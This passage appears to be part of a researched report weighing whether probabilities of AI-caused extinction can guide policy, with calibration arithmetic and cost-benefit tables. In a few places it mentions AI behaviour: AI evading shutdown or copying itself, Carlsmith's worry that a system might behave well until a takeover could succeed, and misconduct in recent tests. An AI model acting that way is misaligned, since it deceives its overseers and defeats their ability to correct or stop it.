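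Findings about dangerous abilities bear more directly on the main disagreement. Epoch AI reports that during 2025 OpenAI raised its rating of its models' risk in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. The worried respondents to the AI Digest survey had given that only a 30% chance, mainly because they did not expect models to be much help to people without expertise. OpenAI also raised its rating for autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown, from low to medium, the second lowest of its four levels. The sceptics in the 2023 study said they would change their minds if AI were shown to copy itself and evade shutdown without human help, and a medium rating falls well short of such a demonstration.

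## Whether a probability for an unprecedented event can be justified

None of the forecasts that researchers have scored so far was about AI destroying humanity, and if that forecast came true, nobody would be left to score it. Some critics conclude that any probability of AI catastrophe is only a guess, and that governments should not act on it. The best-known statement of this view is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor. Their argument runs as follows:

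1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to the public.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting how often similar events have happened, by deriving it from a model they both trust, or by pointing to a record of accurate forecasts.
3. Nothing similar enough to AI extinction has ever happened.
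4. There is no reliable theory of how likely it is.
5. Nobody can measure how good a forecaster is at predicting it.
6. So governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit this conclusion to public policy. They have no objection to academics forecasting AI risk, and think the results may help companies. They also largely agree that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events, but they argue that the existing estimates for AI lack support, which could in theory change.

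### What asteroids have that AI lacks

Nobody has seen an asteroid impact big enough to end civilisation, but scientists can still estimate how likely one is. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency depends on energy, then extend the pattern to sizes nobody has recorded. They can also use data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions about physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this method, so they do not think the lack of a precedent alone rules out a well-founded probability.

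The same method, counting small accidents and extrapolating to large ones, may not work for AI. Small and large asteroids obey the same physics, but an AI system that people can switch off may behave quite differently from one that they can't. Carlsmith worried that a system might behave well until an attempt to take over was likely to succeed. If so, the number of small accidents would be a poor guide to the chance of a takeover.

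The more common method is to find a reference class, a set of past events whose frequency serves as an estimate for the new one. Car insurers use accidents among similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. The choice is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that someone predicting whether Greece would leave the eurozone could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency changes.

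People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. They seem right that no reference class settles the matter. No technology has destroyed humanity, which suggests a very low probability, but many large mammals died out after humans arrived, which suggests a high one. A forecaster choosing between these precedents must first decide whether advanced AI will be more like a tool or a rival species, which is most of what people are arguing about.

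Models do not help much either. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon and does not know only which bust it is. Forecasters of AGI have tried to build models too, for example by assuming that it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is correct, it helps only to estimate when AGI will arrive, and the largest disagreements are about what happens afterwards.

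Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think analysts cannot even begin to assign probabilities to many possible catastrophes because they have not imagined them. They blame this partly on the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones, and propose that analysts systematically write and refine disaster scenarios alongside the quantitative work. This could produce a more complete list of dangers. But somebody would still have to judge the probability of each scenario, and people who spend their time inventing disasters may come to think them likelier than they are.

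AI also differs from asteroids in having no baseline risk without human intervention, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out. Scientists can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact before considering efforts to deflect it, and climate scientists can ask what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions. But AI companies will always do some work on control, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. A forecaster can still compare the risk under two different policies, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI. A government choosing between the policies needs that comparison more than it needs an estimate of the total risk. Ord's one in ten is not much help with the comparison, because it already allows for an unspecified amount of human effort.

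### How to catch an exaggerator

A forecaster who has neither past frequencies nor a model to base an estimate on can still ask people to trust a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record should persuade people about AI extinction. If someone who had called many elections correctly predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to a very different kind.

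They also argue that a track record cannot show whether someone exaggerates small risks. In their example, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The two answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would it take for F, the better forecaster, to have a 95% chance of getting the better score?

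With the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened, the answer is around a hundred million. With the Brier score it is around a trillion. This is because few of the questions can reveal the difference. Only 1% of them have a true probability below 1%, and even on those G is wrong by less than one percentage point. If G's lowest forecast is ε, the average gap between the two forecasters' scores is proportional to ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score. Luck also affects the average score, and its effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, N. For the gap to stand out from the luck, N has to be roughly

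1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score

With ε at 0.01, these are a hundred million and a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

The calculation is right, but the set-up makes detection much harder than it has to be. Because F and G answer different questions, either can easily score better through luck. If they answered the same questions, their forecasts would be identical on 99% of them and most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1%, and the rest would not help distinguish F from G, so it would be better to ask only about rare events.

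That makes a much smaller test possible. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true chances are tiny. If 1% were right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If none happens, that is fairly strong evidence that the forecaster overestimates the chances. The table shows how many events are needed to meet the same standard for other forecasts.

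| Forecast given to every question | Questions needed, if none of the events happens |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% | 787 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The XPT's AI experts gave a 3% probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 0.38%. Organisers could probably find enough questions to reveal poor calibration in someone who habitually gave probabilities this small, since many unlikely events, such as coups, bank failures and large earthquakes, might happen somewhere each year. The questions would have to be close to independent, because 300 questions about one war might provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones. The 38 XPT questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored are too few to reveal poor calibration in someone who always says 1%.

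Passing this test would not validate anyone's estimate for extinction caused by AI, which can happen only once. A person could be well calibrated on earthquakes and still exaggerate the danger from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a track record cannot establish the probability. But it can show whether someone habitually overstates small risks, and if people with high estimates for AI did so more than others, that would be a good reason to discount their estimates.

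Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the logarithmic score encourages exaggeration. They argue that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of their range, because giving an event a probability of zero brings an infinite penalty if it happens. This overstates the problem, since a forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or practically zero gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 1%, not 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards the average, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". Even so, the average is better for most decisions.

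Their worry about reciprocal scoring is more convincing. Now that the XPT's medians are public, participants in a future tournament could predict one another's answers by starting from those medians and adjusting them slightly. The range of estimates might then narrow even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

### Extraordinary claims

David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave Carlsmith's scenario a chance of one in five million, thinks high estimates fail a more general test, Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Applying the rule to existential risk, Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, writes that it is not enough to show that a claim is physically possible, or to offer a few considerations in its favour. The rule follows from how evidence should change a probability:

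odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

To raise a probability from one in a million to one in ten, a person needs evidence about 110,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at 2% needs only modest evidence to reach one in ten. The rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is therefore correct, but people can't use it to settle who must produce such evidence until they agree on a starting probability.

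In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad what makes a claim extraordinary. He replied that he just means implausible, and that "we're mostly back to priors", the probabilities people hold before looking at the evidence. Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence therefore gives his side little independent support, because a person who finds an AI takeover quite plausible will not think the rule applies to it.

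Thorstad gives some reasons for starting with a low probability of human extinction. Many species last for millions of years, and humans are especially hard to kill off because they are numerous, widely spread and able to plan. He knows of only one mammal species that died out in a pandemic, a rat on a single island. These are good reasons to doubt that a disease will wipe out humanity, but they are less relevant to a capable opponent, or to a future in which people survive but lose control.

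Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) gives a more abstract reason. People could make countless strong claims about the long-run future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. For example, Thorstad would readily put the probability that everybody will have to listen to Christmas carols forever below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He thinks longtermists' most ambitious claims should also get very low probabilities until someone argues for them.

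This works well against detailed predictions, such as that existential risk will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 and stay low for a million years. It works less well against AI catastrophe in general, which could happen in many ways. Even if each way is very unlikely, catastrophe may not be, just as someone may well win a lottery in which each ticket has a tiny chance. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticised, replied that the carols scenario was far less credible than the claims it was supposed to resemble.

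Thorstad's most detailed argument about AI is against one version of the danger, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) argues that nobody has adequately supported the growth assumptions this idea depends on. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the change would characteristically take months or at most years. *Rebooting the singularity*, a later paper, replies that a weaker version of the hypothesis has much better arguments behind it and would be almost as worrying for AI safety.

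That reply seems right about Ord's estimate, which requires AI that surpasses people but not AI that surpasses them a thousandfold within months. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study expected AI to surpass people by 2100. The claim that such systems would take control and keep it still needs strong evidence.

Pierson objected that many true predictions would have sounded extraordinary in 1750, such as people going to the moon or wiping out smallpox. Thorstad agreed that some extraordinary claims are true, but said the important question is whether people can recognise them. Suppose one extraordinary claim in 10,000 is true, and a group of careful thinkers accepts 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the claims it accepts will be true. To do better, the group would need to accept a much smaller share of false claims or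 start with claims that are more likely to be true.

### Ruling out the threats that can be checked

Thorstad has also noticed a pattern in the estimates, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable". As researchers examine threats such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change, they usually conclude that extinction is very unlikely. Longtermists then worry most about the threats that are hardest to examine, such as future AI and engineered pandemics. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* predicts that random error alone would produce much the same pattern.

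Pierson suggested to Thorstad that if scientists have shown that asteroids pose little danger, it might be perfectly reasonable to attribute most of the remaining risk to things they cannot check. Thorstad agreed, but said that the total risk estimate should also fall, and that the probability removed from asteroids should not be added to AI.

Gibert compared this to an author who believes every sentence in a book but is sure there is a mistake somewhere. If the book has 50 sentences and the first 49 are correct, the author should conclude that the mistake is in the last one. But that follows only if there is separate evidence of a mistake. Thorstad and Gibert agreed that existential risk is different, because there is no separate evidence that something must go badly wrong this century. Finding that one threat is harmless therefore gives no reason to worry more about the next.

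Thorstad goes further and thinks people should worry less about the next warning. This can also be reasonable if the same unreliable process produced all the warnings. Suppose a list of ten threats is equally likely to come from a good source, where half the threats are real, or a bad source, where 5% are. At first, the tenth threat has a 27.5% chance of being real. If the first nine turn out harmless, the list almost certainly came from the bad source, and the chance for the tenth falls to about 5%.

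How far this applies to AI depends on whether the earlier warnings came from the same people using the same reasoning. Learning that no large asteroid is on its way should hardly change anyone's view of AI. Thorstad's better example is Yudkowsky, who once feared that self-replicating nanobots would kill everyone. According to Thorstad, Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI to build superintelligent AI as the only protection against them. Yudkowsky now expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. That is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but not Ord's estimate or those of thousands of surveyed researchers. Pierson pointed out that effective altruists had also warned about pandemics before Covid-19. Thorstad answered that they had warned about pandemics that could end humanity's future, and that Covid-19 was nowhere near that severe.

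Sometimes a claim is hard to check because its supporters will not explain it. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) discusses Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. He told Pierson and Gibert that when he asks for a detailed argument, people say the details are too dangerous to share. He once asked a senior effective altruist why they did not tell the CIA, and got no answer. The secrecy may well be sensible, but outsiders cannot give much weight to an argument they have not seen.

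### Why put a number on it at all?

Hickman (2024), who has worked for both the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers make those claims clearer and easier to hold people to.

She imagines one person who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would go up only to 10.2%. These numbers show what each person expects to see, as well as that they disagree.

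The first person's estimates are also inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, gives an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's own overall estimate. Hickman does not mention this, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said only that the risk was negligible and that an attack would make it less so.

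Her main example of a forecast without a good reference class is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the winter of 2021–22, some news articles said that Russia would not invade, and the American president called an invasion a distinct possibility. The combined forecast of an invasion on Metaculus rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone following the forecast would have had a clearer warning than most newspaper readers. The example shows that people can forecast usefully without an obvious reference class, but AI extinction is a much harder case, because forecasters could watch the Ukraine crisis develop, compare it with other crises, and find out within weeks whether they were right.

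Narayanan and Kapoor complained that a repeat of the XPT might give different numbers. Hickman says this is an advantage, because forecasts should change as evidence comes in. That is true of changes like those before the invasion, but not of changes caused by a question's wording, such as the one that moved the public's median from 5% to one in 15 million.

Scott Alexander defends assigning probabilities to one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. On a strict frequentist view, a probability is the share of similar cases in which something happens, so a one-off event has no probability. Alexander replies that people already say humans are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050, and would say the same of the Andromeda galaxy, though reaching Andromeda is far less likely. Percentages let them express the difference without inventing more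 adverbs.

He also argues that a probability does not have to show how much someone knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. So does a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and so does an unknown process with two outcomes randomly labelled "heads" and "tails". Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask separately. This is a good reply to people who think it is dishonest to give a number without much evidence. But a legislator does need to know how much evidence there is, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is that there is too little.

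Alexander's strongest argument is about the forecasting group Samotsvety. If its members say that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached, the 17% has several useful properties:

- Events to which they give 17% happen about 17% of the time.
- Other good forecasters would arrive at a similar number independently.
- The number rises and falls with the evidence, by amounts that most people find sensible.
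- Traders who rely on such numbers do better than those who guess.

Alexander thinks a number with these properties deserves to be called the chance of the event. He says anyone who objects can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

Alexander's own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%, but it does not yet have most of these properties. Nobody can check whether such forecasts are calibrated, good forecasters have arrived at numbers that differ by orders of magnitude, and four months of sharing evidence and arguments in the XPT barely changed their estimates. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI less firmly than those about impeachment. His disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore mainly about how useful a probability can be when nobody has been able to test it, rather than about what a probability is.

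Alexander also says that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on probability* called this idea "insane". The trouble is that the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, and a person with no knowledge has no reason to prefer one division over another. If the outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, each gets a half. If catastrophe is split into extinction and permanent loss of control, there are three outcomes with a third each, and the probability of catastrophe becomes two thirds.

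Alexander does not rely on the 50%, because people do know some relevant things. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability, but AI seems more dangerous than a typical technology, which is a reason to start higher than for most. This reasoning is sensible, but it leaves a very wide range of probabilities and again requires deciding what AI is most like.

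### "Negligible" is an estimate too

The lack of a reference class is a problem for low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor write in an essay that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Hickman asks "by how much?", and a reader of the essay wondered how the two could be so confident if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay. Until someone does, it has no more support from frequencies, theory or track record than the claim that restrictions would help.

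Thorstad is in a similar position. When pressed on another podcast, he said he would put total existential risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's one in six, which Pierson and Gibert took to be about one in 600. His figure for Carlsmith's scenario was one in five million. The two numbers cover different periods, but if he holds both, nearly all the risk must come from something other than power-seeking AI. He has dismissed asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war as likely causes of extinction, and is doubtful about pandemics. Perhaps he was answering loosely on the podcast, or leaving a lot of room for unknown dangers. Either way, a very low estimate for AI needs explaining as much as a high one does. His estimate depends heavily on the 0.1% he gave to Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty.

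Someone who refuses to estimate the risk cannot also say it is small. An estimate, at any level, can at least be checked for consistency with the person's other beliefs. For example, someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and AI extinction a one-in-a-million chance must, to be consistent, believe that humanity will survive AGI at least 799,999 times out of 800,000. They may be willing to defend that, but most people would want to reconsider. Such checks can rule out some wrong numbers, though they cannot produce the right one, so a careful estimate is better than an arbitrary one even when nobody can derive it from data.

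### Who has to prove it

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls only on people who want restrictions. They base this on the principle that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

There are good reasons for this rule, and criminal courts use a similar one for similar reasons. But a jury that acquits a defendant for lack of proof has not found that the defendant is probably innocent. Similarly, legislators could decide that nobody has justified a ban on advanced AI and still think there is a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. The burden of proof governs what the state may do, and a failure to meet it doesn't show that an unknown risk is small.

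It is also debatable whether the burden of proof should fall on regulators, where Narayanan and Kapoor put it. In most countries, a company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, because a bad drug harms people other than the company. A company that builds an AI system with a small chance of ending human control also imposes a risk on everybody else, and reasonable people can reject its assurance that the chance is low enough. Who should bear the burden depends on whether AI development is more like speech or more like selling drugs, which probability theory cannot settle.

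Narayanan and Kapoor admit that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on. A rule requiring such evidence before any restriction would then fail when restrictions mattered most. The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes a related idea in Narayanan and Kapoor's later work, that policymakers can separate "speculative" risks from others and give them low priority. Misconduct in recent tests has already made that distinction less clear.

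Their rule is most persuasive for costly and coercive measures, such as stopping AI development altogether. A government that did this because of Ord's one-in-ten estimate would owe the public a much better explanation than Ord, by his own account, was trying to give. The rule is less persuasive for cheaper measures, such as making companies report dangerous behaviour in their systems. Governments already prepare for nuclear escalation, even though Hickman cites James Acton as saying that forecasting it is about as hard as predicting a modern American election from the results before 1804.

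## Deciding what to do when the probability is unreliable

Governments and donors have to decide how much to do about AI even if nobody can justify a probability. Ord thinks people who doubt his one-in-ten estimate can often skip the argument about the number. In *The Precipice* he asks readers to suppose the risk is one in a hundred instead, and says a risk of either size "would be a key global priority".

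Arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk, whatever the risk is. If a catastrophe means the death of all eight billion people alive today, and future generations don't count, then

expected lives saved = 8 billion × risk × 1/100

| Risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord) | 8 million | $125 |
| 1% (Ord's sceptic) | 800,000 | $1,250 |
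| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) | 304,000 | About $3,300 |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | $125,000 |

The first row is too favorable to the measure, because Ord's 10% includes catastrophes that people survive. For comparison, *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that malaria nets save a young child's life for about $4,500. The measure saves a life for less than that at 10%, and for slightly less at 0.38%. At 0.01% it is a poor buy for a charity, but it still costs far less per life than the $11.8 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death in 2021.

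When a measure has serious drawbacks, the decision to adopt it can depend on which estimate is right. Suppose that halting AI development for ten years would halve the risk, but would also delay medical advances that would have prevented one in twenty of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. The delay would lead to 30 million deaths. If the risk is 10%, the halt saves 400 million lives in expectation and is clearly worth it. If the risk is 0.38%, the halt saves about 15 million, half as many as the delay loses. The break-even risk is 0.75%, so Ord's sceptic, who puts the risk at one in a hundred, would favour the halt by a small margin, and a superforecaster who puts it at 0.38% would oppose it.

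These figures are invented, and a different guess about medicine would move the break-even point. But any measure with losses this large will have a break-even point, and the published estimates vary so widely that many of these points will fall within their range. Ord is right about research grants and reporting rules, but his reply can't settle whether to stop AI development.

### What a government should be willing to pay

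Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, work through a real budget. They ask whether the United States should spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, using the cost-benefit rules that American agencies already apply to roads and pollution. By a global catastrophe they mean an event that kills at least five billion people. The calculation has four steps:

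1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
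4. If all the benefit arrives at the end of the decade, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

That is well above $400 billion, and it leaves out foreigners and nearly everyone not yet born. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the case for spending more does not depend on longtermism. They also say their risk estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough for the risks to "exceed some low value".

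How low the risk can be before the package stops being worth its cost depends on how much of the risk the package removes. They assume a cut of 0.1 percentage points, and support this only by saying that it is a low bar. Starting from Ord's estimates, they get a total risk of about 1.85% per decade, so the package would need to remove about a twentieth of it. If the true risk were a tenth as large and the package still removed a twentieth, the benefit would fall to about $65 billion, which is less than the package costs. On the assumptions they consider more realistic, which include a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are 20 times the costs, so the package would still be worth its cost after the same tenfold error. The conclusion is therefore fairly robust only if they are about right about what the money can achieve.

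Most of the money in the package would go to pandemic measures, for which the case is stronger. Pandemics about as bad as Covid-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion, seem to happen roughly once a century. That record alone justifies the pandemic measures, without a forecast of anything unprecedented. AI has no such record, but at most $10 billion of the package would go to it.

At the cautious valuation in the four steps, $10 billion of AI safety work pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. If Ord's 10% is spread evenly over the century, the work would have to remove about 1/700 of the decade's risk. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is spread evenly up to 2100, it would have to remove about 3%, which still seems achievable. For someone who puts the century's risk at 0.01%, also spread evenly, the work would not pay for itself even if it eliminated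 the decade's risk.

The superforecasters put nearly all of their estimated risk after 2050, so the benefit of research now would have to come mostly from making later decades safer. That seems reasonable to expect, but it is another assumption.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments for this kind of policy and no more. A government that gave overwhelming moral weight to the loss of future generations would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to fund tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, partly because precautions overlap. In their example, two precautions against engineered diseases each halve the risk. If the risk starts at 1%, the first precaution lowers it by half a percentage point and the second by only a quarter of a point.

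In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model an ideal planner who weighs the enormous growth AI might bring against the chance of extinction. The planner would pay a great deal for safety even if that chance is low, and may prefer not to develop AI at all if the risk cannot be cut to zero. The preference against developing AI can reverse if there is no limit to how much better off people can become.

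A simple version shows why. Suppose life without advanced AI is worth 95 on a scale that stops at 100. A planner should then accept at most a 5% risk of extinction to reach 100, however rich AI would make everyone. If there is no ceiling, and life with AI would be worth a thousand times as much as life without it, the planner should accept any risk up to 99.9%. With the ceiling, someone who shares Ord's estimate of one in five if AGI arrives should refuse, and someone who shares the superforecasters' estimate of 1% should go ahead. Without the ceiling, both should go ahead. So two people who agree about the probability can still disagree about whether to build AGI, because they disagree about whether there is a ceiling.

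### Is this Pascal's wager?

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in the use of extinction estimates to set policy. If extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents all future lives, avoiding it should always be everyone's top priority, whatever the probability. They think the problem remains even if only the billions of people alive today count, because a 1% risk would still seem to demand drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

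If 10%, 1% and one in a billion all lead to the same policy, the estimate doesn't affect the decision, and nobody has much reason to check it. This is a serious objection to saying that any small probability is enough to justify the policy.

The usual reply is that one in a hundred, or one in a thousand, is far larger than the probability in Pascal's case. Greaves and MacAskill point out in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that driving 500 miles or cycling 35 carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and that wearing a seat belt or a helmet isn't considered fanatical. They suggest that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe, which is ten times the chance of death on one of those trips. They assume the money would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where one would otherwise happen,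 so their estimate requires an original risk of only about one in a thousand.

The comparison supports government spending on AI safety. A one-in-100,000 chance of saving eight billion people saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of $12,500 each, and few safety regulations save lives that cheaply. A charity that cared only about people alive today would do better to buy malaria nets, which save a life for $4,500. It would prefer AI safety only if it also counted future generations.

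The reply is much weaker for a single donor. Greaves and MacAskill consider a gift of $10,000 and put its chance of preventing a catastrophe at one in ten billion. (That follows from their $1 billion figure, but the example they give with it uses $10 billion, which would make the chance one in 100 billion.) The closest everyday precaution they can find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which has about a one in a billion chance of helping, and they doubt that this chance is why people wear one.

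Pascal's objection concerns the probability that an action makes a difference, which can be minute even when the danger is large. On these figures, donating $10,000 to reduce AI risk saves 0.8 of a life in expectation among people now alive, compared with about two if the money goes to bed nets. The AI donation is the better choice only because it has a very small chance of helping to secure a very large future, which is close to what worried Narayanan and Kapoor.

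Some philosophers would accept that conclusion because the alternatives are also unattractive. Suppose someone can save 1,000 people for certain, or take a 99% chance of saving 10,000. Most people would take the chance. They could then be offered another bet with 99% of the previous chance of success and ten times as many lives, and so on. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of success is one in a trillion. Anyone who refuses the last bet must either refuse some step along the way, where ten times the lives did not make up for a trivially lower chance, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively favor taking such long shots, but consider the objection to doing so one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. That seems right, and it is a good reason for a government to base its AI policy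 on the interests of people alive today.

### When high risk makes prevention less valuable

The expected size of the future depends partly on the level of risk. Someone who thinks humanity faces great danger in every century should not expect humanity to last long, so preventing one catastrophe does less good. Thorstad develops this point in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute.

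Suppose the total risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and all centuries are equally valuable. Surviving this one then gives humanity 1/*r* centuries in expectation, including the present one, so

value of lowering this century's risk by *d* = *d* / *r* centuries

| Risk this century | Risk in later centuries | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Value of cutting this century's risk by 0.1 points |
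|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | One in six | 6 | About 7 months |
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 10 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 years |
| One in six | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000 years |

In the first three rows, a given reduction in risk is worth less the more dangerous the world is. This is awkward for longtermists, who tend to give high risk estimates and also claim that prevention has astronomical value. If AI is only part of the total risk, eliminating the AI risk still leaves humanity exposed to the other risks.

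Thorstad applies this to a well-known estimate of the value of preventing extinction by disease. Once he adds the other risks and assumes that today's efforts lower only near-term risk, GiveWell's recommended charities look like better value, perhaps by orders of magnitude. A model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes that humanity will settle the stars. In it, preventing extinction is better than helping people now only if the risk stays below about 1.34% a century, or about 0.145% if each new planet takes 1,000 years to settle. Ord estimates the total risk this century at one in six, which is above both thresholds.

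The last row of the table shows how longtermists could avoid this problem. If this period is unusually dangerous and the risk will soon fall to a very low level, surviving it is worth an enormous amount. AI might even cause that fall, if people keep control of it and use it to manage the other dangers. But this argument needs a separate prediction about thousands of centuries, which even an accurate estimate of this century's risk cannot replace. Thorstad thinks nobody has supported that prediction well enough.

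Population decline may also make the future smaller. Most demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking around 2100. The economists Geruso and Spears project no more than about 30 billion future people even on their most optimistic fertility rate, whereas MacAskill had imagined 50 million billion. None of this much affects the calculation for people alive today. Someone saved from an AI catastrophe might die in a different kind of catastrophe, but if the other risks total less than one in ten this century, as Ord's table implies, that removes less than a tenth of the benefit.

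### Acting on a range

So far, this report has used one probability at a time. People who think the evidence cannot support a single number can instead hold an imprecise credence, which is a belief represented by a range or set of probabilities. They then need a rule for acting on it, because they no longer have a single expected result to maximise.

Suppose a government considers every estimate of the risk from 0.01% to 10% admissible and has three options. It could carry on as before, fund a safety programme that would remove a tenth of the risk with money that could have saved 50,000 lives elsewhere, or back the ten-year halt, which would halve the risk but lose 30 million lives. The table shows the expected net lives saved compared with carrying on.

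| Option | Risk 0.01% | Risk 0.38% | Risk 1% | Risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety programme | 30,000 | 3 million | 8 million | 80 million |
| Halt | −29.6 million | −14.8 million | 10 million | 370 million |

The halt becomes a better choice than the programme when the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.94%. Two officials with the same evidence could therefore choose differently if each insisted on a single number. One who took the ordinary midpoint of the range, about 5%, would choose the halt, while one who took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 0.3%, would choose the programme.

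Mogensen defends a more permissive rule called maximality, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every admissible probability. The programme has a higher expected value than carrying on throughout the range, so carrying on is ruled out. The programme and the halt each have the higher expected value on part of the range, so the government may choose either. This seems an honest description of the evidence, though it leaves open the biggest decision, which is whether to choose the programme or the halt.

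It is also sensitive to the edges of the range. The programme breaks even at a risk of about one in 16,000. If the government extended its range down to one in 20,000, doing nothing would become permissible again, even if everyone thought such a low number very unlikely to be right.

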